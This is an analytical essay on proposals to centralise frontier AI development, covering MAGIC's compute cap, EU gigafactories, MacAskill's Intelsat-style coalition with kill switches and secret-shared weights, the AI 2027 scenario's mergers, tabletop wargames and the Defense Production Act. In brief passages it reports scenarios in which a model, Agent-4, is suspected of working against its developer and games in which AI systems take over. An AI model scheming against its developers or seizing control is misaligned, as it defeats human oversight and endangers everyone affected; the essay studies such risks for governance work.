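Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban anyone else from using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and make cloud companies enforce the limit. They would also stop exporting AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would remain legal. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, argues that the cap would let MAGIC study how to control powerful systems without having to race anyone.

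MAGIC would be slow by design. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. They would make slightly more capable models only after that, and would stop whenever they could not prove a model safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for safer designs of this kind. MAGIC might therefore spend years on the first step, which would hold AI at roughly its 2023 level.

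The cap is a weak point. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit of 10²⁴. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, outsiders could match GPT-4 without breaking the cap in under three years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the cap over time, but it is already very low. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, about 145 H100s would reach it in 100 days. If governments cut the cap to a third every year, then after five years a single H100 could exceed it in two months, and inspectors who can find a large data centre can't watch every server. Without large experiments, algorithms outside MAGIC would probably improve by less than a factor of three a year, so the cap might last longer, but enforcing it would still become harder each year.

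Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, since most advanced AI comes from a small number of places.

### How each would change the pace

A rough calculation can compare the two proposals using December 2025 estimates for the five American developers, which had 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total, 1.7 million of them at OpenAI. It assumes that research input is proportional to compute, that λ is 0.4 and that the companies share nothing with one another. It also generously assumes that the European laboratory already had its million H100-equivalents at that date.

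| Arrangement | Pace of software progress at the most advanced developer (OpenAI alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| European laboratory added, all its results secret | 1.0 |
| European laboratory added, all its results public | 1.2 |
| Five American developers merged and working flat out | 1.7 |
| MAGIC with the same five developers' chips, a quarter of its research on capabilities and half its time spent waiting for safety proofs | 0.5 |

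The European laboratory would speed up the leader only through what it published. The figure of 1.2 is an upper limit, because the laboratory would keep its most sensitive work secret and spend some effort on applications. If OpenAI has since tripled its compute, the limit falls to about 1.07.

Worldwide research would increase, but perhaps not by much. The laboratory's chips would add about a sixth to the five developers' total if they were extra chips, but if factories were already selling every chip they could make, the laboratory would only take chips from other buyers. A model that treats the whole world as one developer would exaggerate the effect of a European laboratory, because it would count the new researchers as part of a single team.

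MAGIC fits that single-developer assumption almost exactly, since it would have one stock of compute and no legal competitor, although its scientists would work in separate compartments for security. Its pace would depend more on its rules than on its resources. Even if all its research went into capabilities, waiting 40% of the time would cancel the gain from merging. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

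A long period of restraint could make a later takeoff faster. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and MAGIC collapsed after five years, developers would have 32 times as many chips as when it began. At λ = 0.4, their research would go four times as fast as with the original number. MAGIC's controls on chips would reduce this risk, but only while governments enforced them.

### What Europe is building

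The EU's programme of AI gigafactories, large data centres that companies, universities and public bodies can use, is the closest thing to a CERN for AI that it has paid for. The Commission announced the programme in February 2025 and received 77 expressions of interest. In July 2026 the Commission asked for bids to build up to seven gigafactories. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from private investors. The whole programme would cost about a twentieth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

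The EU's share of the public money is up to €5 billion, but only €1 billion is available now, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's report. The rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips would still be American.

The deadline for bids was originally 12 November 2026. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, first moved it to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a newer date of 30 December for the larger sites. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said governments had asked for more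 time to arrange their funding. Some had to wait for their parliaments to vote, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

Shared funding brings delays of this kind. If a project needed money from 18 governments, the number that have joined the gigafactory scheme, and each independently had a 95% chance of approving its share on time, the chance of all 18 doing so would be about 40%.

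Demand may be a larger problem. Fakti reports that some bidders doubt that many European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Complaining might get the bidders better terms, but their doubt is plausible. The gigafactories would in any case do little for the pace of frontier AI, because each would divide its chips among many customers whose research would stay separate. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* says that each smaller gigafactory would need at least as many advanced processors at first as Europe's most powerful existing AI factory, and three times as many later.

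Supporters of a European laboratory consider this far too little. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues for a single pan-European research centre instead. The think tank Centre for Future Generations suggests in its *Raise the bar submission* to the Commission that RAISE, the EU's planned institute for AI in science, could become the laboratory's research hub if the Commission designs it well.

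CERN itself is now working on large AI models for physics. On 15 October 2026 it announced a statement of intent with Mistral, the French AI company, to build a model of particle collisions. They plan to train it on billions of simulated collisions so that one system can identify particles, spot unusual signals and help design detectors. A chain of specialised programs now does much of this work. The project may speed up physics, and Mistral may learn something about training large models, but the two organisations are not trying to build AGI.

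### Whether the CERN model suits AI

Physicists share CERN's accelerator because no university could build one. AI researchers can work from anywhere on rented chips, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have no need to gather at a joint laboratory. Juijn and colleagues reply that the chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly, so they must be concentrated on at most five campuses. They also think that renting from American cloud companies would leave Europe dependent on those companies. These are good reasons for Europe to own a large cluster, but AI still differs from particle physics, because several companies already have more computing power than the proposed laboratory would and no company owns a large collider.

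*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that a new laboratory would stay two or three model generations behind the leaders unless they paused. Judging by the compute figures, the gap would at least keep growing. If OpenAI has five million H100-equivalents and has been tripling its compute each year, it had one million about a year and a half ago. The European laboratory would fall another year behind for every year it did not expand. The Centre for Future Generations points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders in early 2025 with far fewer resources. But DeepSeek was largely using methods that others had already shown to work, and the European laboratory would have to find new ones.

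National governments also like their contributions to come back as contracts. The European Space Agency places work with each country's companies roughly in proportion to what that country pays. In AI, a similar arrangement would cause delays, because splitting the chips equally between two countries would set back the largest training run by about six months. The Centre proposes spreading grants and smaller projects across the member countries while keeping the largest models with one central team. That might satisfy governments that wanted research money more than those that wanted a data centre.

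Hiring may be harder still. EuroHPC struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. The Centre proposes to found the laboratory under the same part of EU law, which allows flexible pay, and blames EuroHPC's difficulties partly on self-imposed restrictions. Average pay of €500,000 is generous for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues note that companies were already offering top researchers millions of dollars in shares. The Centre says that EuroHPC was operating within ten months of the first proposal, but the gigafactory bids show that governments can be slow to fund projects even when the organisation is set up quickly.

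MAGIC would have less trouble competing for staff, because nobody else could legally do the work. But its scientists would have to accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar work after they left. Some of the best might prefer to leave the field, which would slow MAGIC further.

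## MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI: a coalition that would train larger models and keep the right to stop

MAGIC would use its monopoly to develop AI slowly from the start. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, also proposes a single international project, but his would train much larger models than any company and slow down only at the most dangerous moments. He based it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

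### How Intelsat worked

The American government wanted satellites partly to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global system with other countries. The government first considered a separate deal with each country. Joseph Pelton, who later worked for COMSAT and Intelsat, writes in Quest's *Commercial Space* (2025) that the Europeans negotiated together and insisted on an international organisation. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

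Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), each member paid a share of the estimated $200 million cost and received the same share of the ownership and votes. COMSAT managed the system and hired manufacturers. It spread contracts among the members in proportion to their payments only when bids were equally good, so it did not have to accept a slower or worse supplier for the sake of fairness.

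In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar write that the United States started with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. These figures don't quite fit together, because later members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have diluted a 60.1% share to just under half. The starting share was probably nearer 61%.

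For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, members with another 12.5% of the votes had to agree besides that majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed at least some European votes. To prevent a stalemate, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days for some decisions about the first satellites. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

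Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. According to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, it had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price. The members had hoped to cover the whole world by late 1967 but did so only in July 1969, after a rocket carrying one of the satellites failed in September 1968 (COMSAT, 1969). By COMSAT's own account (1978), membership grew from 11 countries to more than 100.

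Intelsat's clearest effect was on which satellite system the world got, and it probably did not make satellite communication arrive sooner. COMSAT ordered Early Bird before anyone signed the Intelsat agreement. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, was planning its own network of satellites in lower orbits, and Forethought thinks this would probably have been the fastest route to an international service. But AT&T's network would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because poor countries could use them with cheaper ground stations.

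Intelsat's monopoly lasted for more than a decade. In 1965 the United States banned launches of rival communications satellites from its territory, and Europe had no rocket that could carry such satellites towards their high orbits until Ariane in 1979. American control weakened sooner, as a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% from 1973 and COMSAT stopped managing the system in 1979. President Reagan allowed competitors in 1984, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

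### The proposed AGI project

MacAskill published his plan in January 2026 as Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, a stricter definition than many writers use.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes the best chips, to make China more likely to join later.

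| Owner | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear for those that have not joined |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could run the project from day to day. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a say over a few decisions would give other countries most of the benefit without burdening the project with bureaucracy.

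The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute of the largest known training run, Grok 4's. A member could exceed it only with permission, and only if inspectors could check that the new model would be unable to automate much AI research.

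### Faster first, slower later

MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. He accepts that this would bring AGI forward. In exchange, the developers would be far enough ahead of everyone else to pause and resume. He expects much more labour to be available for safety research once AI systems can do it, so he values a month gained after that point more than a month before it.

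The head-start formula, ln(n)/g, estimates the acceleration. The last column of the table shows the case where the largest run could use only the project's chips in the United States, which would be half the total.

| Size of the project | Head start if runs grow 4 times a year | If runs grow 5 times a year | If they grow 4 times a year and the run uses only American chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |
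| 10 times | 20 months | 17 months | 14 months |

Three pauses of three months each would use up almost all the time gained from a training run three times as large. AGI would arrive at about the same date as without the project, but the pauses would come when MacAskill thinks they are most useful.

The formula leaves out the supply of chips and money. Merging the five leading American developers at the end of 2025 would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by 3.5, so a project with three times the compute looks possible. Ten times OpenAI's compute would have been about 17 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips then in use worldwide. A project could still do a training run ten times as large by moving chips from products and experiments to training. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on present trends. The United States' 52% share of a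 run ten times as large would cost over $5 trillion, about a sixth of its annual GDP.

It also leaves out the research that the ban would stop. Take the earlier example of four equal developers, with λ = 0.4 and half of each one's results reaching the others. If the project hires one company and the other three must leave frontier research, the remaining company loses the ideas it got from them, and software progress slows by about 30%. Tripling the chips for experiments would barely make up for this. The project would avoid the loss by hiring the other companies' researchers too, but the plan doesn't require that.

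Setting up the project would also take time. Intelsat needed two years to get from the American law to the international agreement, and that was quick because few countries took part and the United States didn't depend on any of them for technology. In AI, the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, so allies could hold out for better terms while the companies' own training runs kept growing.

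### Could the allies stop the United States?

The two-thirds rule gives the allies less protection than Intelsat's rules did. If all shares carried votes, the United States would need about 15% more, from nearly all the other founders' shares or with help from later members. But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American 52% would be just over two-thirds of the remaining 77%, so the United States could meet the threshold alone. It could also do so before the project sold any of those shares, unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total.

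The only firm check would then be the rule that six founders must agree, and the draft treaty omits it. The draft also doesn't list pausing or resuming a training run as a major decision. It does require a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, which could include rules for when training must stop. Without such rules, the right to stop would belong to whoever has 52% of the votes.

MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards against a takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each could act alone, one leader's mistake could halt the project. With nine countries and a 2% chance each year that any given one misuses its switch, the project would have about a one-in-six chance of being shut down each year. If several had to act together, the United States might seize the sites before they agreed.

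In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and destroy its own if others broke the rules. But if the allies destroyed the half of the chips outside the United States, they would set American training back by only about six months. If the project had ten times as much compute as any company would have had, the Americans would still have five times as much.

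Splitting up the weights would be a stronger safeguard, because a country can't run a model if it can't read the weights. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method. To require six founders out of nine, a programmer chooses a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key that unlocks the weights, and gives each founder the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. The chips still have to unlock the weights to run the model, and a government that controlled the building could try to copy the unlocked weights, so the scheme also depends on tamper-proof chips.

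How much the votes would slow a takeoff depends on what counts as deployment. If it means selling a model to the public, the allies could delay products while research continued at full speed. If it also means using a new model as a researcher inside the project, any four founders could delay the takeoff. A 60-day dispute, Intelsat's limit, would take up a third of a six-month takeoff.

### Would outsiders respect the ban?

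Any country that stopped training frontier models would be in good standing. It could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive some of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the ban on training these models would lose all AI-related trade.

These rewards may be too small for China. Half of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally among them and half by population, which would give China less than 1% of the project. China could also buy shares as a later member, but even the whole 23% would not let it block a major decision.

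The limit would be much easier to enforce than MAGIC's. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes about 145,000 H100s, and inspectors can find a data centre of that size. Finding one in China would not be enough to stop it, though, and by the end of 2025 China already had enough chips for a run about 14 times the limit. As with MAGIC's cap, better algorithms would weaken the limit unless the project kept lowering it.

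Intelsat's monopoly survived a Soviet rival, Intersputnik, which began in the early 1970s and stayed small. But the Soviet Union was behind in satellite technology and needed few international circuits, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China has much stronger reasons to build its own AGI. The founders' strongest leverage would be chipmaking equipment, as American rockets were in the 1960s. Withholding it would limit future Chinese data centres more than existing ones.

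American companies would have to accept the ban too. Congress reserved half of COMSAT's shares for the telephone companies and other carriers. MacAskill would similarly let companies buy into his project, but those it didn't hire would give up their main business.

### Four ways to govern AGI

MacAskill compares his plan with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
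|---|---|---|
| A project run by the United States alone | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucratic; harder to keep secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing and more time to deal with risks; possibly better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian governments; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

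An international project could gain a larger lead than a purely American one if the allies gave it first access to new chips and chipmaking machines, and supplied researchers who would not work for an American monopoly. The allies' existing chips would help less. Countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% of the computing power in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, and adding all of that to an American project would gain about a month. If the allies would sell the machines to a purely American project anyway, the international version might well be slower.

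Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and says MacAskill doesn't currently intend to pursue this line of research. He expects many of the details to be wrong. He tentatively prefers the plan to the alternatives, but worries that such an unusual arrangement would make poor decisions or concentrate too much power compared with well-regulated companies.

On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discussed the case for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, as Intelsat treated satellites, and whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. They also discussed a separate proposal by MacAskill that needs no merger. Under it, when AI passed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

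MacAskill has become more doubtful about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would speed up progress only modestly, and that companies would make their AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. If both turn out to be true, there would be less need to stop at a critical moment, and the coalition's larger training runs would mainly bring AGI sooner.

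## AI 2027 and other exercises in which governments merge AI developers

MacAskill's coalition would need a treaty before it could train anything, but scenario writers and game designers have mostly asked what governments would do if they had only months. The most detailed answer is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. Governments merge AI developers twice in the story, once in China and once in the United States.

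AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Kokotajlo's team wrote it as a forecast and does not recommend what the governments in it do. They chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. They thought progress that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

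### China pools its chips first

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader orders the country's AI companies to start sharing their research immediately. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective around DeepCent, and by the end of 2026 its members are exchanging model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. The government builds a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips.

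The collective begins with almost half of China's AI compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the rest runs recommendation algorithms and other services or is scattered among small clusters. By August 2027 the collective has 75%, according to the notes, but in the main text "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent.

It is hard to tell how much this merger speeds China up, because in February 2027 Chinese spies also steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. By August the gap between the companies has narrowed from six months to two. But AI systems now do much of the research, so each month brings far more progress than it used to. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a progress multiplier, where 10 means that a developer makes ten weeks' worth of improvements to its algorithms in one week.

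In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so a six-month lead equals about nine months of ordinary research. The multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so a two-month lead equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research. China therefore has more research left to do to catch up than it did in early 2026, even though it has merged its developers and stolen a model.

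Pooling helps China more clearly with security. When the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks, 40% of China's AI compute is already at the guarded site, cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do little immediate damage.

### The American merger

In AI 2027, the American president considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027 but decides to wait, because advisers from the technology industry warn him that it would destroy what makes the company productive. In August, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened.

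The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 at almost full speed, though its safety team suspects the model of working against the company. In the other, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and spends October training a weaker but more transparent model, which lets DeepCent catch up. In November the president uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies, which sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

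In the story, American companies have about 70% of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave 20 points of that out of the merged project because those chips are in small clusters, have critical uses or would be too hard to secure, so the project has about 50%. Merging the five largest American developers at the end of 2025 would have produced a similar share, 38% to 51%. OpenAI, the leader, would have started from only 11% to 14%, so it would have gained more than OpenBrain does.

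The merger would probably face more legal obstacles in reality than it does in the story, where the heads of the trailing companies agree not to sue and accept token payments in return for places in the new organisation. The story values the world's working AI compute in 2026 at $1 trillion, so the 30% that changes hands would be worth at least $300 billion. The chief executives might give that up for a place in the new organisation, but their shareholders would get no such reward and could sue the directors. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the plan would be a legal and political nightmare if the chief executives resisted.

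The merger also causes no delay. OpenBrain has its full advantage in compute by December, a month after the deal, although chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia need different software. The notes to the scenario mention this problem for China, whose mix of chips makes its training code slow and prone to failure until the stolen Agent-2 fixes most of these problems within a month. The American project has better AI systems than Agent-2 by November, so a quick fix is consistent with the rest of the story. A merger in 2026 would not have had help from such systems.

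### How much faster the merged project goes

With 2.5 times the compute, OpenBrain would go about 1.4 times as fast if λ were 0.4.

The AI Futures Project seems to have assumed a much higher λ for this stage. In a passage about enforcing a treaty, it estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's compute could do research only about 5% as fast. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and progresses half as fast, mainly because it lacks chips. Both figures imply that λ is close to 1, in which case the merger makes OpenBrain 2.5 times as fast.

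The high value of λ follows from the story's assumption that experiments are the bottleneck. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Together they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, because they spend so much time waiting for experiments. Extra chips would therefore help a great deal. If λ were 0.4 instead, a merger would gain less and cheating on a treaty would be easier, since the hidden cluster could make progress about 30% as fast as the whole country had.

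Even so, the ending with the merger reaches superintelligence later. OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027 if it keeps using Agent-4, and in April 2028 if it slows down and then takes over its rivals' chips. Agent-4 multiplies the pace of research by about 70, and the safer model that replaces it by 20. A merger that made research 2.5 times as fast would not make up for that loss.

### Why the gain goes to safety

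OpenBrain wants its rivals' compute to protect its lead while it checks that its models do what people intend. The table gives the estimated share of its time that OpenBrain could spend on these checks instead of advancing its models and still keep up with DeepCent. The estimates assume that the two companies start level and that DeepCent never stops advancing its own models.

| OpenBrain's compute compared with DeepCent's | Time it could spend on safety if λ = 0.4 | If λ = 1 |
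|---|---|---|
| 2 times (before the merger) | 24% | 50% |
| 5 times (after the merger) | 47% | 80% |

By either estimate, the merger gives OpenBrain a lot of extra time, which it at first uses to work on safety. Hundreds of safety researchers join the project, and by January 2028 they have a model that is more capable than its predecessor and, as far as they can tell, well behaved.

In February the president abandons this caution and chooses to race for a decisive victory over China. In April some of the safety researchers beg for more time before the project relies on a superintelligent successor, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The government in this scenario has the lead in compute that Aschenbrenner hoped would let it slow down, yet it keeps racing.

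The merger also alarms China, which fears that it will soon be unable to catch up with the United States. China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a joint project with China, like CERN or Intelsat, but reject it along with every other option. Eventually the two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty under which both sides replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI.

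By then, a committee of 10 to 20 people, roughly half technology executives and half government officials, including the president, must approve any change to the rules that the American AI follows. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for them to plot in secret. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he and his co-authors did not expect full nationalisation. He thought AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners.

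### Games with live players

Before publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. They have since run games that start from its scenario. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one player's account, describes a game with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another his chief of staff, and another the whole AI safety community. The author played a rogue AI.

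The results seem to depend heavily on who wants a deal. In one game, a cautious American government led an international pause, and the human players kept control easily. In another, China was the cautious government, but it had too little compute and influence to bargain with. Even Brazil would not back its proposal, and the AI systems took over. *AI 2027* does not report how often players merged companies in the exercises that informed it.

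Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018 by researchers mostly at British universities, has a longer record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Teams represent the United States, China and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and compete to build "radically transformative AI".

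Companies in these games rarely cooperated unless a government had nationalised them or drawn them into a public-private partnership. Nationalisation was easier for teams playing China, and partnerships were easier for teams playing the United States. Even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, players struggled to trust one another and often cheated.

Those findings fit the two mergers in *AI 2027* quite well, including the difference between China's direct order and the American bargain with chief executives. But the games also suggest that a merger's gains are limited. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. If rivals steal a merged project's results, its extra speed comes only from its chips. In many games the losing country then used force to stop the winner from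 deploying its system.

One session in Paris brought together 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. According to *Beyond human control* (2025), the American team blocked all chip exports to China within the first hour, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the chance of an invasion of Taiwan.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* describes a session called Two Moonshots, in which China has launched a national AI programme and an American company asks Washington for support.

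The players could not easily avoid judging whether both sides' technical claims were true, and judging them was presumably hard. Many wanted capital investment and looser energy rules, and they also considered giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. All of these measures would speed up a company without merging it with its competitors. The set-up may have encouraged such ideas, because the players had to respond to a company's request for help.

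### What the games can't measure

Neither the games nor written scenarios can show how much a merger speeds up research, because their creators decide the pace in advance. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, for example, is a variant of *AI 2027* in which several developers are close together at the front. It deliberately keeps the original timeline so that readers can compare the two stories with few other differences. It therefore explores in detail how rival AI systems might behave, but it does not test whether a divided industry would be slower.

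These exercises are also weak evidence of how likely a merger is. The lessons from Intelligence Rising come from interviews with its three senior facilitators, and the findings describe recurring patterns without tabulating them. The players are mostly people who already worry about advanced AI or work on it, and they don't lose jobs or money by agreeing to merge in a game. A president in the game can also take over a company without waiting for a court to rule.

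The exercises are also not independent. The tabletop games helped shape *AI 2027*, and later games started from its plot, so a merger that appears in both may be a single idea that designers and players borrowed from each other.

A game reveals how people react to one another's moves. After 43 games, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors were much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese lead if an agreement guaranteed that Western countries could keep governing themselves.

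### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to renew most of it every few years. The act lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving part of a company's capacity or limiting how much of a resource it may use for a given purpose.

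The American merger in *AI 2027* would need the power of allocation. A president could try to order cloud companies to reserve computing time for OpenBrain and to cap how much its competitors may use for training. Governments have rarely gone that far. One recent example came in April 2020, when the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

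The Defense Production Act doesn't let the president compel anyone to accept a contract of employment, so the government could use it to pool chips but not researchers. In AI 2027, that gap would have been serious in 2026, when people still directed the research, but minor by late 2027. The act also no longer lets the president take property outright, a power that Congress let lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to transfer ownership of data centres would need the companies' consent or a new law.

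A less famous provision of the Defense Production Act (DPA) could matter more in practice. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competing companies, and gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust suits. This would let developers share research, or slow down together, while remaining separate firms.

### The scenario and the events of 2026

*AI 2027* has been more accurate about the technology than about what governments would do. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Tripling the speed of algorithmic research would roughly double overall progress, since algorithms account for about half of it. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was also about a doubling. OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months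 of that year. The story overestimated electricity use. It has American AI using 33 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than Epoch AI projected in 2025 for the end of 2027.

China has not merged its AI developers. In the autumn of 2026, when AI 2027 depicts them sharing weights, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others were still releasing competing models.

The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA in February 2026, much earlier than in the story and for a different purpose. The threat was aimed at AI companies that would not accept its terms. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to them and Anthropic was holding out, according to the newsletter ExoBrain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be making such threats, and over 300 employees of Google and 60 of OpenAI signed a petition supporting Anthropic. The merger in *AI 2027* depends on rival executives siding with the government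 against their own companies' independence, whereas Altman, at least in public, sided with a competitor.

Since then the government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of the most advanced models and early access to them. Altman had also suggested that OpenAI might give the government some of its shares.

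On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) describes promises about internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

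These steps resemble the committee in *AI 2027* before the merger, but with much less power. That committee includes officials who help manage OpenBrain and can vote to stop using a model. The accord leaves that decision to each company, which also keeps its own chips, staff and results. None of these steps changes n in the formula for a pooled project.

AI companies have also asked for a waiver from antitrust law. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, even if they do it for safety. A promise from the Federal Trade Commission not to prosecute would only partly protect them, because private parties could still sue for three times their losses. A voluntary agreement under the DPA or a new act of Congress would protect the companies better.

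A waiver for joint pauses would slow AI development, but one for exchanging research, like the drug companies' waiver for penicillin, could make four equal developers about 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.4. OpenBrain would gain about as much, at the same λ, from taking its competitors' chips.

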